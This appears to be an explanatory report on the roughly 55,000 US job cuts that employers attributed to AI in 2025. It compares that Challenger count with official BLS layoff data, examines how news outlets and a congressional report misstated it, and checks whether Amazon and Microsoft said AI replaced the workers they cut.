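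## How large is 54,836 beside all US job losses?

The 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 made up 4.5% of Challenger's tally, or 6.15% without the DOGE cuts. US employers actually laid off or discharged workers about 21.2 million times that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and 54,836 is about 0.26% of that.

| Total for 2025 | Number | 54,836 as a percentage |
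|---|---:|---:|
| All announced cuts | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| Announced cuts without the two DOGE categories | 891,645 | 6.15% |
| Official layoffs and discharges | 21,239,000 | 0.26% |
| Official layoffs and discharges, private employers | 20,216,000 | 0.27% |
| All departures, including quits and retirements | 62,803,000 | 0.09% |

### Announced cuts without DOGE

Journalists usually give the first of these percentages. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, for example, wrote that AI was a reason for 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts US companies announced. But the 1.2 million includes both DOGE categories. Subtracting them gives:

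293,753 + 20,976 = 314,729

1,206,374 − 314,729 = 891,645

54,836 ÷ 891,645 = 6.15%

The subtraction makes a bigger difference to the year's growth. Announced cuts rose 58% from 2024 with the DOGE cuts and 17% without them. (Leaving out all government employers gives 24%, because that also takes 38,375 ordinary government cuts out of the 2024 total.)

AI-attributed cuts also account for more of this smaller increase. Cuts outside the DOGE categories rose by 130,287, and AI-attributed cuts rose by 42,094, almost a third as much. This doesn't mean that AI caused a third of the increase, since some employers may only have changed the reason they gave.

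A reader could remove other categories too. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), the year-end release, lists another 9,058 cuts under "Federal Cuts/Shutdown", and also removing these brings AI's share to 6.2%. Without store and plant closings as well, it is nearly 8%. Each removal raises the percentage while the number of AI cuts stays the same. Removing the DOGE cuts is reasonable because they had no counterpart in 2024, but companies close stores every year.

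### Official layoffs and discharges

The official figure comes from JOLTS, a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces that the bureau uses to estimate how many people employers hire and lose nationwide. Layoffs and discharges rose 6%, from 20,014,000 in 2024 to 21,239,000 in 2025. The 2025 total averages about 58,000 a day, slightly more than the 54,836 cuts employers attributed to AI in the whole year. Challenger's count of cuts for all reasons, 1.2 million, equals 5.7% of the official total.

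Articles from early 2026 may use a lower official figure. FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's database, gave 20,846,000 before the bureau's annual revision in March. The cuts attributed to AI are 0.26% of either figure. They would be hard to detect in the official series, since the revision lowered the estimate for December 2025 alone by 96,000, which is more than all the cuts attributed to AI that year.

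The percentage is higher for 2026. Employers laid off or discharged about 1.8 million people in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026). At that rate, employers would lay off or discharge 19.8 million people in eleven months, and the 142,393 AI cuts announced through November would equal 0.7% of that total. AI's share of announced cuts in the same period was 20.6%. In May, the record month, the AI count would equal about 2% of official layoffs.

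The AI count would look much larger beside net job growth, but so would almost any layoff figure, because net growth is the small difference between millions of people starting jobs and millions leaving them. In 2025, employers made 63.0 million hires and 62.8 million people left their jobs. In November 2026, US payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and employers attributed 20,992 planned cuts to AI.

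### Why the official total is so much larger

The 0.26% figure compares the sizes of the two counts and isn't strictly a share, because some of the 54,836 cuts may not be among the 21.2 million layoffs. Employers may cancel or delay a planned cut, make it abroad, or get rid of the job without laying anyone off.

For example, Challenger recorded 293,753 DOGE cuts in 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates only 100,000 federal layoffs and discharges, 26,000 more than in 2024. Federal quits rose by 99,000, and other departures, which include retirements, rose by 114,000. The bureau therefore did not classify most of the additional departures as layoffs. The figures are not directly comparable because Challenger's includes contractors, whom the bureau counts under their private employers. Still, a technology company that offered buyouts could produce the same discrepancy on a smaller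 scale.

Companies can also announce job cuts after making them. In October 2025, UPS said it had cut 34,000 operational jobs, about 70% more than it had projected earlier in the year, as Bloomberg reported in ThinkAdvisor (2025).

Challenger's sources mostly cover large layoffs. The federal notice rule, for example, applies to companies with at least 100 workers that plan to lay off at least 50. In official data, most layoffs happen at small workplaces. In October 2025, the peak month for AI cuts that year, workplaces with fewer than 250 employees accounted for 81% of private-sector layoffs and discharges, and those with 5,000 or more for 1%. These figures somewhat overstate the role of small companies, since each branch of a big chain counts as a separate workplace, but a restaurant that lets two cooks go won't issue a press release even if it belongs to a chain.

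Much of the official total is also ordinary turnover. It includes people fired for misconduct, seasonal workers whose jobs have ended, even if they will be back next year, and anyone suspended without pay for more than a week. In construction, the bureau estimates 2,059,000 layoffs and discharges for 2025, while Challenger counted 8,649 announced cuts. Builders let crews go when a project ends and hire again for the next one. The survey counts events, so a worker who loses two jobs in a year is counted twice.

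It would be wrong to apply AI's 6.15% share of announced cuts to all official layoffs, which would give about 1.3 million AI layoffs. Employers that announce large corporate cuts are not representative of those that lay off builders and seasonal staff. AI's share of all layoffs could still exceed 0.26%, because a small firm could replace its only bookkeeper with software without announcing it.

### Do announcements predict layoffs?

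Two analyses suggest that Challenger's total contains some advance information about layoffs, even though it covers so few of them. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, compared quarterly announcements with JOLTS layoffs, excluding the pandemic. It used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another beyond what the second series' own past values can do. Past announcements did improve forecasts of layoffs, and the result was significant at the 1% level. Despite the test's name, this does not show that announcements cause layoffs, or that the two series are similar in size.

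In *There are Growing Signs of Weakness in the US Job Market* (2025), Goldman Sachs economists Manuel Abecasis and Pierfrancesco Mei reported that Challenger's data and WARN notices typically move about two months before initial claims, which are new applications for unemployment benefits. They considered claims less noisy and more representative.

The monthly figures for 2025 are weaker evidence that announced cuts predict official layoffs. Employers announced the most cuts in March, mainly because of DOGE, but official layoffs that month were the lowest of the year, at 1,595,000. October's 153,074 announced cuts coincided with the year's highest official figure, 1,891,000. Official layoffs then fell to about 1.66 million in November and stayed near that level through January, although a two-month lead would have suggested a rise. Econbrowser expected layoffs to increase into 2026. The June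 figure of 1.8 million was close to the 2025 monthly average.

Yardeni QuickTakes' *Challenging The Challenger Report*, a market commentary, questioned the October jump at the time because unemployment claims had not confirmed it. The government shutdown had interrupted the official data, but Bloomberg estimated that claims fell to about 218,000 in the last full week of October, about four times the AI count for all of 2025. However, Goldman Sachs reported that WARN notices were at their highest since 2016, apart from the start of the pandemic, so the increase in announcements was probably real even if it was not typical of the whole labor market.

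Goldman's economists also suspected that Challenger had partly double-counted a warehouse layoff that month. They did not name the employer, but it may have been UPS, whose earlier projection works out to about 20,000 jobs. If Challenger counted both that plan and the full 34,000, it counted those jobs twice. Correcting this would raise AI's share of non-DOGE cuts only slightly, to 6.3%.

The official measures don't always agree with each other either. Claims and JOLTS layoffs moved closely together before the pandemic but much less so afterward, according to Econbrowser's *Unemployment Insurance Claims, Layoffs, Recession*. The data firm Haver Analytics earlier found a 68% correlation between announced cuts and monthly payroll changes over ten years, but that result is a poor guide today, perhaps partly because of this change. The American Staffing Association's *The week of April 22, 2026*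 (2026) called layoff announcements "not indicative of broader trends in the labor market".

All of these comparisons use Challenger's total. None tests whether AI-attributed cuts predict anything, which would be difficult because the AI series is so short.

### Goldman Sachs' count of AI layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put layoffs attributed to AI at 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total for the same period is 193,226 (214,218 through November minus 20,992 in November). Goldman's count is about 8% higher.

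An earlier Goldman total, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, helps to date the difference.

| Total since May 2023 | Goldman Sachs | Challenger | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Through April 2026 | 136,000 | 120,960 | 15,040 |
| Through October 2026 | 208,000 | 193,226 | 14,774 |

From May to October 2026, Goldman counted 72,000 layoffs and Challenger counted 72,266. Their April counts were also close, at about 21,900 and 21,490, so nearly all of the gap between their totals arose before April 2026.

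Like Challenger, Goldman counts only layoffs that companies attribute to AI, so the definitions don't explain the gap. Goldman may have included some early announcements that Challenger classified elsewhere, such as Workday's 1,750 cuts. Adding all 20,219 of Challenger's "Technological Update (possibly AI)" cuts for 2025 would more than close the gap. Challenger's running total was briefly 7,624 too high in March 2026, but copying that error would account for only about half of the difference. The cause remains unknown without Goldman's list of companies.

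Goldman's count is probably not independent of Challenger's. Both begin in May 2023, when Challenger first recorded AI as a reason, and their recent monthly figures are nearly the same. Goldman may use Challenger's data or collect the same announcements, and either way its count only weakly confirms Challenger's.

Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's count also misses hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman estimates AI's net effect on employment separately, with a model.

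Goldman's economists also track how often companies discuss AI and staffing on calls with investors, which gives much larger percentages. In the two reporting quarters before November 2025, about half of the technology sector's discussions of layoffs mentioned AI, though an executive can mention AI and layoffs on the same call without saying that one led to the other. Abecasis and Mei found, however, that only a few S&P 500 companies had explicitly referred to AI when discussing large layoffs.

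### What a small national share can hide

Losses in one industry could be serious even with a national figure of 0.26%. Technology companies accounted for about 51,000 of the AI cuts in 2025. The closest official category, the information sector, had 447,000 layoffs and discharges that year. The technology companies' AI cuts equal about 11% of that number, more than forty times the national figure. The comparison is rough because the official sector includes film studios and broadcasters but leaves out many computer-services firms, and Challenger's technology category includes Amazon.

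Layoffs in the information sector rose by 52,000 from 2024, almost the same as the number of technology cuts attributed to AI. But the sector had slightly more layoffs in 2022, before Challenger had recorded any AI cuts, so the similarity doesn't confirm the AI figure.

The losses could be even more concentrated within particular occupations. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and that its August 2026 research described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Challenger doesn't sort its cuts by occupation, so its tally can't be used to test this. But if, for example, 5,000 of the cuts fell on an occupation with 100,000 workers, one in twenty of those workers would lose their jobs, while the loss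 would equal about 0.02% of national layoffs.

Regional losses are just as hard to see. Announced cuts in Missouri, a state that rarely stands out in the tally, reached 10,362 in November 2026, up from 105 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld. That was 14% of the national total for the month. Challenger does not publish AI cuts by state, and such a table would be unreliable because it assigns some cuts to the location of a company's headquarters.

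A layoff also hurts more when the worker takes longer to find another job. Employers made 1.5 million fewer hires in 2025 than in 2024, and Abecasis and Mei warned that unemployed people were finding it harder than usual to get work. A designer who loses a job to software may be competing with other recently laid-off designers for fewer openings.

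## How did the news report the figure?

The AI count became widely known through a CNBC article on 21 December 2025, which put layoffs attributed to AI at nearly 55,000. Other outlets repeated the number and credited CNBC. CNBC's figures match the November report, in which Challenger counted 54,694 AI cuts out of 1,170,821 in total. Challenger's year-end report, with the final count of 54,836, came out eighteen days after the article.

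### From Challenger to CNBC

Fortune (2025) reported the count before CNBC did, giving it as 48,414 on 6 November, the day Challenger released its October data. The Washington Times (2025) printed 54,694 on 4 December, the day Challenger released its November data, in a general story about layoffs that mentioned AI alongside restructuring and tariffs.

CNBC's story focused on AI and named well-known companies. According to Communicate's *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (2025), which retells the article, CNBC reported the count alongside job cuts of 14,000 at Amazon, around 15,000 at Microsoft and 4,000 at Salesforce, and also mentioned IBM, CrowdStrike and Workday. The article included a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimate that AI could already perform tasks associated with 11.7% of US jobs. It also described companies turning to automation to save money amid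 inflation, high borrowing costs and tariffs, and quoted Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany, who suspected that many of them were using AI as a convenient explanation.

Little of this came from Challenger. Its November report discussed only one employer's cuts by name, Verizon's, and did not mention MIT. But a reader who sees the count and the company totals in the same article could easily mistake the totals for a breakdown of the count.

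### Three counts and two totals

Five numbers circulated in the coverage, and four of them are Challenger's.

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 54,694 | AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2025 |
| 54,836 | AI-attributed cuts, all of 2025 |
| 54,883 | Not in Challenger's November or year-end report |
| 1,170,821 (1.17 million) | All announced cuts, January to November 2025 |
| 1,206,374 (1.21 million) | All announced cuts, all of 2025 |

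Challenger's own figures differ because some stop at November and others include December. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) shows that employers announced 35,553 cuts in December and cited AI for 142 of them. That lowered AI's share from 4.7% through November to 4.5% for the year but barely changed the AI count, so "nearly 55,000" fits both periods. The figure held up partly by luck. If December had been like October, the count would have ended the year near 86,000, and every article that gave 55,000 as the figure for 2025 would have been badly out of date within weeks.

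The origin of 54,883 is unclear. TelecomLive's *AI layoffs in 2025 crossed 50,000* (2025) credited it to Challenger "via CNBC", but Communicate's retelling of CNBC gives only "nearly 55,000". The figure is 47 higher than the year-end count of 54,836. It can't be an early version of that count, because November's running total plus December's 142 gives exactly 54,836. The mistake is tiny, but it suggests that the outlets that printed 54,883 did not take it from Challenger's reports. The HR Digest's *What the AI-Related Layoffs in 2025 Say About the Future of Work* (2025) used both 54,883 and "over 55,000".

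A different error came from Challenger itself. As first issued, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report November 2025* (2025) put the rise in total cuts at 54%, which the firm later corrected to 62%. Fortune (2025) repeated the 54% on 9 December, and BenefitsPRO used it the next day in the headline *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025). A careful reader could have caught the error, because the release's table of cuts by industry gave the correct total for the first eleven months of 2024. The corrected release by Blumenfeld still contains a similar error, giving the full-year total for 2001 as the total "through November".

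### From "cited" to "directly behind"

Communicate wrote that employers' layoffs were "directly attributed to AI", but its headline was that AI "was directly behind" them. The HR Digest called the layoffs "driven by AI". International Business Times UK's *Did AI Take Over 50000 Jobs in 2025?* (2025) opened by describing thousands of people worldwide as "laid off and replaced by AI". Even Gizmodo's skeptical *AI Gets the Blame for 55,000 Layoffs in 2025* (2025) described 55,000 jobs as "lost directly to AI".

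All of these phrases leave out the employer who gave the explanation. Challenger used causal language itself. In three consecutive sentences of its November release, the firm wrote that AI "was cited for" the month's cuts, "is responsible for" the year's and "has led to" those since 2023, so a reporter who copied either of the last two phrases was quoting it accurately.

The MIT estimate changed in a similar way. Communicate said AI could perform tasks associated with 11.7% of jobs, and TelecomLive shortened this to say AI could "handle 11.7% of U.S. jobs".

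### Wrong percentages

Gizmodo put the AI cuts at "less than 1% of all job losses", but its own figures, 55,000 out of about 1.1 million, give 5%. The statement would be true of official layoffs and discharges, since the AI count equals about 0.26% of them, but the article was about Challenger's total. Gizmodo correctly reported that employers had attributed more than twice as many cuts to restructuring as to AI, and nearly six times as many to DOGE and its downstream effects.

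Kantipur's *More than 50,000 jobs could be lost due to AI by 2025* (2025) greatly overstated AI's share of layoffs. The Nepali newspaper reported 122,000 technology layoffs worldwide, a total from the tracker Layoffs.fyi, and attributed at least 50,000 of them to AI, citing *The Times of India*. That would be 41%, almost nine times the share in Challenger's data. The 50,000 appears to be Challenger's count, which covers all industries and draws on a different set of announcements. Through November, Challenger had recorded 153,536 technology cuts at US-based employers, more than Layoffs.fyi had found worldwide, so one tracker's figure cannot be a subset of the other's.

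International Business Times UK reported 166,000 technology layoffs worldwide, about 37,700 of them linked to AI and automation, citing another tracker that it did not name. Challenger's AI count for technology, about 51,000, is about a third higher, although it covers only US-based employers. The article did not explain the difference.

### Adding up the companies

The totals that CNBC gave for Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce add up to 33,000:

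14,000 + 15,000 + 4,000 = 33,000

That equals 60% of 54,836, but it does not show that the three companies made up three-fifths of the AI count. International Business Times UK encouraged that reading by writing that the three companies and IBM "reportedly appear on this list" of employers that had named AI, and then giving their full layoff totals.

Microsoft cut 6,000 jobs in May and 9,000 in July, according to Burleigh (2026), in *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs*. The AI count could include the July cuts but not the May ones, because Challenger recorded no AI cuts in the first five months of the year and only 10,375 by the end of July. Salesforce's 4,000 cuts would fit within the 7,000 AI cuts Challenger recorded for September. So at most 27,000 of the 33,000 cuts can be in the AI count, or 49% of its total.

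This maximum is correct only if Challenger recorded 14,000 cuts for Amazon. If it recorded 30,000, as its October tables suggest, the three companies could account for as many as 43,000 AI cuts, or 78%. If it recorded Amazon's 14,000 under AI but Microsoft's and Salesforce's cuts under other reasons, the share would be 26%. The sum of 33,000 can't narrow this range, because it counts the companies' job cuts regardless of the reason Challenger recorded. Two of CNBC's other examples, Workday and CrowdStrike, announced their cuts too early in the year to be in the count.

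### Representative Foushee's report

Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress from North Carolina, used Challenger's count before CNBC did. On 11 December, her office released a report on AI and jobs and opened an inquiry to companies, according to its announcement, *Amid Historic Layoffs Surge, Rep. Foushee Releases Report on AI’s Impact* (2025).

The *Congressional Report into AI’s Impact on American Jobs* (2025), from Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's office, states in the first of its "major takeaways" that 54,694 jobs were "lost in 2025" in reductions specifically cited as AI-related. The number comes from Challenger's November report and counts cuts employers had announced rather than jobs lost. Several of the congressional report's other Challenger figures come from the October report, including the 153,074 cuts announced that month. Foushee's office called this the highest monthly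 total since 2003, but employers had announced more cuts in both February and March 2025. It was the highest total for any October since 2003, as Bloomberg Government's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) correctly reported.

The second takeaway names 14 companies with "significant layoffs linked to AI restructuring". Their cuts total about 120,000, more than twice the 54,694 attributed to AI, even using the low end of each range and leaving out Lenovo, for which Foushee's office gave only a percentage. UPS's 48,000 cuts and Microsoft's 15,000 are together enough to exceed the AI count. The office did not present the list as a breakdown of that count, and it could not be one.

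The office listed more than 13,000 cuts that Verizon announced in November, but Challenger attributed only 6,280 cuts to AI that month across all employers, so most of Verizon's cuts can't have been in the count. The office also included about 600 jobs in Meta's AI unit and more than 200 AI workers at Google, though nothing in those entries suggests that software took over their work.

Foushee used the figures to argue for better data on AI and employment, a case that doesn't depend on the exact count. In June 2026, the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee (2026) announced a bill, the AI Workforce Impact Study Act, and again gave 54,694 as the number of jobs lost. Her colleague Greg Casar was more accurate in the same announcement, saying that companies were "laying off workers citing AI". Newer data would have helped Foushee's argument. The year-end count had been available for more than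 five months, and the count for 2026 had already passed it.

### Growth or share

*Fortune* published two articles less than three weeks apart that gave opposite impressions of the same year-end data. In January, Burleigh's headline contrasted promises that AI would create jobs with the 1.2 million jobs "slashed" in 2025. Employers cited AI for fewer than one in twenty of those cuts. Further down, Burleigh explained that federal workers were the largest group and that technology companies had also overhired. In February, Zillman wrote that companies mentioned AI for "just 55,000, or 4.5%" of the cuts.

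Reports that stressed AI-driven job loss tended to cite how much the count had grown. CBS News correctly noted that the 2025 count was more than 12 times the 2023 count, but the 2023 count was very small and began only in May. CBS News also quoted Andy Challenger, who said that pressure on companies to show results from AI "means jobs being replaced with artificial intelligence", a stronger claim than his firm's count can support.

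More reassuring reports emphasized AI's small share of the cuts. The Washington Times (2026) linked DOGE to 26% of the year's cuts and listed AI among "additional factors". BenefitsPRO said that AI accounted for less than 5% of the total, but also claimed that closings and reorganizations "would be happening regardless of technology needs". Challenger's data cannot show that, since a company may reorganize because of AI.

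The two kinds of report could also cite different MIT research. CNBC used the 11.7% estimate of what AI can do, while Gizmodo cited a finding that 95% of organizations with AI projects had seen no financial return.

AI's share of job cuts rose in 2026. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business article, reported that AI was the leading stated reason again in May. Its summary mentioned a surge in AI-driven layoffs and the month's total of 97,006 cuts in the same sentence, so a quick reader might attribute all of the cuts to AI. Employers had cited AI for 38,579 of them.

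By August, skeptics were questioning employers' explanations. Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey said in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) that he had seen no "compelling evidence" that these companies were automating much work, and that many of them had announced cuts to "impress" investors. The newspaper cited Meta, which cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division in January as it moved money into AI devices. If Frey is right about employers' motives, a larger AI count does not necessarily mean more automation.

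## Did Amazon and Microsoft say AI replaced the workers they cut?

When they announced the cuts, neither Amazon nor Microsoft said AI had replaced the workers. News reports mentioned these cuts, about 14,000 jobs at Amazon and 15,000 at Microsoft, alongside Challenger's AI count for 2025. Both companies talked mainly about removing layers of management. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would shrink the company's office workforce, but he denied that it was the reason for the October cuts. Both companies were also spending record sums on AI data centers, and such spending can lead to job cuts even when AI doesn't replace the workers.

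### Jassy's forecast

Jassy made his prediction in a June 2025 memo to employees, which Amazon posted on its website. He wrote that the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work. He said it was hard to know the eventual total, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years.

Jassy gave no number and named no occupation in his forecast, which covered office staff rather than warehouse workers. Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually build. Those already in use included a rebuilt customer service chatbot and tools that helped outside sellers write product pages. Employees might otherwise have done some of that work, but Jassy didn't say anyone had lost a job to these tools.

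He also tied AI to his goal of running Amazon "like the world's largest start-up", with small teams and quick decisions. He called AI a "substantial catalyst" for this. That makes his later statements harder to interpret, because a cut made to make teams leaner could also be part of his plans for AI.

Jassy sounded more reassuring on a call with investors six weeks later. He promised that AI would make employees' jobs more enjoyable, though he still expected it to substantially change work such as coding and finance (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*).

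### The October cuts

Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced about 14,000 job cuts on 28 October 2025. In her memo, which Amazon published, she said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers, and move resources to the company's "biggest bets". She described the cuts as continuing work that Jassy had set out in a note the year before.

Galetti mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She called it the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that it was helping companies innovate much faster. Amazon therefore needed fewer layers to move quickly, she argued. In this argument AI is a reason to move quickly, so a company could say the same without having automated any jobs.

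Galetti also expected Amazon to find more "efficiency gains" in 2026, "as Andy talked about earlier this year". She was probably referring to the June memo, in which Jassy said such gains would come from AI. If so, this is the closest she came to connecting the reorganization with his forecast, and it concerned future cuts.

She described the 14,000 as an overall reduction after cuts in some areas and hiring in others, so Amazon may have eliminated more than 14,000 existing positions. The figure also isn't a count of dismissals, because most of the employees affected had 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and some presumably found one.

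Two days after the announcement, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He said the reason was culture. He explained that years of rapid growth had left Amazon with many more people and layers, which had weakened the authority of the employees doing the actual work and slowed decisions they should have made quickly themselves.

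He then argued, much as Galetti had, that the technological change under way made it important to be lean, flat and fast. He never answered the question about future headcount.

*CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) attributed the cuts to "mismatched cultural fit", which suggests that the dismissed employees didn't suit the company, although Jassy had been talking about the company's structure. The headline also omitted his qualification "not right now", which is important because he had forecast AI-related reductions only four months earlier.

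Two things support Jassy's denial. Amazon's campaign to reduce management layers was already under way when he made the forecast, and the company could have benefited commercially from saying that AI had replaced its workers, because it sells AI services to businesses that hope to save labor. But Jassy was also urging his own employees to adopt AI, which would have been harder if he had told them it had just eliminated 14,000 of their colleagues' jobs. His statement is good evidence of how Amazon explained the cuts, but weaker evidence of what caused them.

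Challenger's tables imply that it attributed Amazon's October cuts to AI. If so, it did this a week after Jassy's denial became public. Galetti's paragraph about AI may have been enough for the firm's researchers to classify the cuts that way.

### Another 16,000

Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more cuts in January. Galetti said many teams had finished reorganizing in October and others had only now done so. She again said Amazon was reducing layers, increasing ownership and removing bureaucracy, but this time she didn't mention AI. Her closest remark was that the world was "changing faster than ever".

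Andy Challenger thought overhiring and management layers mattered more than AI in Amazon's January cuts, which agrees with what Jassy had said in October. But this view casts doubt on the Challenger firm's own count. Galetti described the two rounds of cuts as parts of one reorganization, so if overhiring and layers explain the second round, they probably explain much of the first, which seems to be the largest single entry in the AI count for 2025.

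Amazon's severance costs also suggest that the two rounds belonged together. The company recorded $1.8 billion in estimated severance for the quarter that ended in September, before it had announced anything. It recorded another $730 million for the following quarter, according to Amazon's results for 2025. Dividing each charge by the round of cuts that followed it gives:

$1.8 billion ÷ 14,000 = about $129,000 per job

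$730 million ÷ 16,000 = about $46,000 per job

Differences in seniority or location could account for some of this gap. The first charge could also have covered part of the January round, because companies record severance once they consider it probable and can estimate it, which may be well before they tell employees. In that case, Amazon was planning more than 14,000 cuts by the autumn, and John Challenger's "potentially 30,000" was a reasonable description of the plan.

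### Smaller cuts later in 2026

Galetti wrote in January that Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. The later rounds were indeed much smaller.

Some of the people Amazon let go had been building AI. In July, the company cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds its large AI models. A spokesperson said Amazon was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers, but did not say how many people were affected (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). The January cuts had also included jobs in this field, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026).

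AI replacement is more plausible in Amazon's October 2026 cuts than in a general removal of managers. Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, mainly in the division that runs its online store (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). The affected teams included customer service, seller support and retail engineering (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). Jassy's June 2025 memo had described AI tools already at work in customer service and in helping sellers, but this overlap doesn't establish that AI replaced the workers. Checking that would require knowing how many customer inquiries Amazon's chatbot handled before and after the cuts, and whether Amazon had moved any of the work to contractors.

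Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services later that month. On 1 December it cut fewer than 1,000 more, in units including books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies. According to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser said the new structure would help teams move fast and deliver on their priorities. He did not mention AI in that statement. A separate notice to Washington State in November listed 95 layoffs from cuts Amazon had announced earlier.

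The autumn and December rounds together cut fewer than 2,250 jobs, at most about a seventh of January's total. Jassy's forecast covered "the next few years", and these rounds are too small to show whether it was right.

### Microsoft's 15,000 cuts

Microsoft announced about 6,000 job cuts in May 2025 and about 9,000 in July, with a few hundred more in between. Its spokespeople described them as organizational changes to prepare the company for a changing market. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had told investors at the end of April that Microsoft was "reducing layers with fewer managers". In July, Phil Spencer, then head of the games business, told his staff that the division would also remove management layers and stop some of its work. Microsoft canceled several games in development, and the resulting job losses are hard to describe as automation, because the company no longer wanted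 the games those people were making.

The suspicion that AI was involved comes mostly from the May round. Two weeks earlier, chief executive Satya Nadella had estimated, in a public conversation with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that software wrote perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects. Bloomberg then found that software engineers made up more than 40% of the nearly 2,000 May cuts listed in Microsoft's notice to Washington State, far more than any other occupation.

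This is consistent with AI replacing engineers, but it also has a simpler explanation. Microsoft employs many engineers in Washington, so even cuts spread evenly across its staff there would have included many engineers. A meaningful test would compare engineers' share of the cuts with their share of the workforce. Nadella's estimate was also about lines of code, and engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing faults, so AI writing a quarter of the code wouldn't necessarily mean the company needs a quarter fewer engineers.

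The official explanation does not easily account for the high number of engineers cut. A company that only wanted fewer managers would not need to cut hundreds of engineers, unless many of them also managed people.

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had told employees that AI saved the company more than $500 million in its call centers the previous year. Althoff was describing productivity, and such savings may come from shorter calls or smaller payments to contractors as well as from layoffs.

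Nadella discussed the layoffs in a memo to staff on 24 July 2025, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*. He acknowledged that they seemed at odds with how well Microsoft was doing, since the company was investing more than ever and its overall headcount was "relatively unchanged". He called this the "enigma of success" in an industry where no company's position is secure. Much of the memo was about remaking Microsoft for AI, but he did not say that AI had replaced the workers Microsoft laid off.

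That autumn, Nadella said on the technology podcast BG2 that he expected headcount to grow again and that AI would let each added employee accomplish more. He was predicting slower hiring for a given amount of work. Jassy had gone further in June and predicted a smaller workforce.

### Did the money go to data centers?

Andy Challenger said "the money for those roles" was going to AI, whether or not the technology was replacing the jobs. That could be true of both companies. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $50.7 billion in 2025 to about $128 billion, mainly because of AI. In February 2026, shortly after the second round of cuts, the company said it expected to invest about $200 billion that year. Microsoft's capital spending, including long-term leases, rose from about $56 billion in its 2024 fiscal year to about $88 billion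 in the year that ended in June 2025.

Payroll savings are small beside these sums. Suppose that each eliminated job had cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is only an illustration:

Amazon: 30,000 × $200,000 = $6 billion a year

Microsoft: 15,000 × $200,000 = $3 billion a year

Amazon's saving would be 3% of its planned investment for 2026, and Microsoft's would be about 3% of its investment in fiscal 2025. Even if each job cost twice as much as assumed, the savings would be around 6% or 7%, so the cuts can't have paid for more than a small part of the data centers.

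They could still have eased the strain. Amazon's free cash flow, the money its operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, and $6 billion is more than half of the 2025 figure. Amazon also planned to invest about $60 billion more in 2026 than the $139.5 billion its operations brought in during 2025, so it needed faster growth, savings elsewhere, its cash reserves or borrowing to cover the difference.

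Data centers also reduce profits gradually, because a company spreads the cost of a server over its useful life and deducts part of it each year. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, told investors in October 2025 that these charges were already affecting margins at its cloud business. If Amazon spread the cost over five years, for example, saving $6 billion a year on payroll would offset the charges on $30 billion of equipment. Executives who wanted to protect margins would have had a reason to cut staff even though the savings could never cover the cost of construction.

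However, Jassy said the October cuts were not really about money, and Amazon was not short of it. Its operating income rose from $68.6 billion to $80.0 billion in 2025, and its operating cash flow grew by $23.6 billion, about four times the illustrative payroll saving. Microsoft's profits were also rising. Both companies could probably have afforded to keep the employees and still build the data centers.

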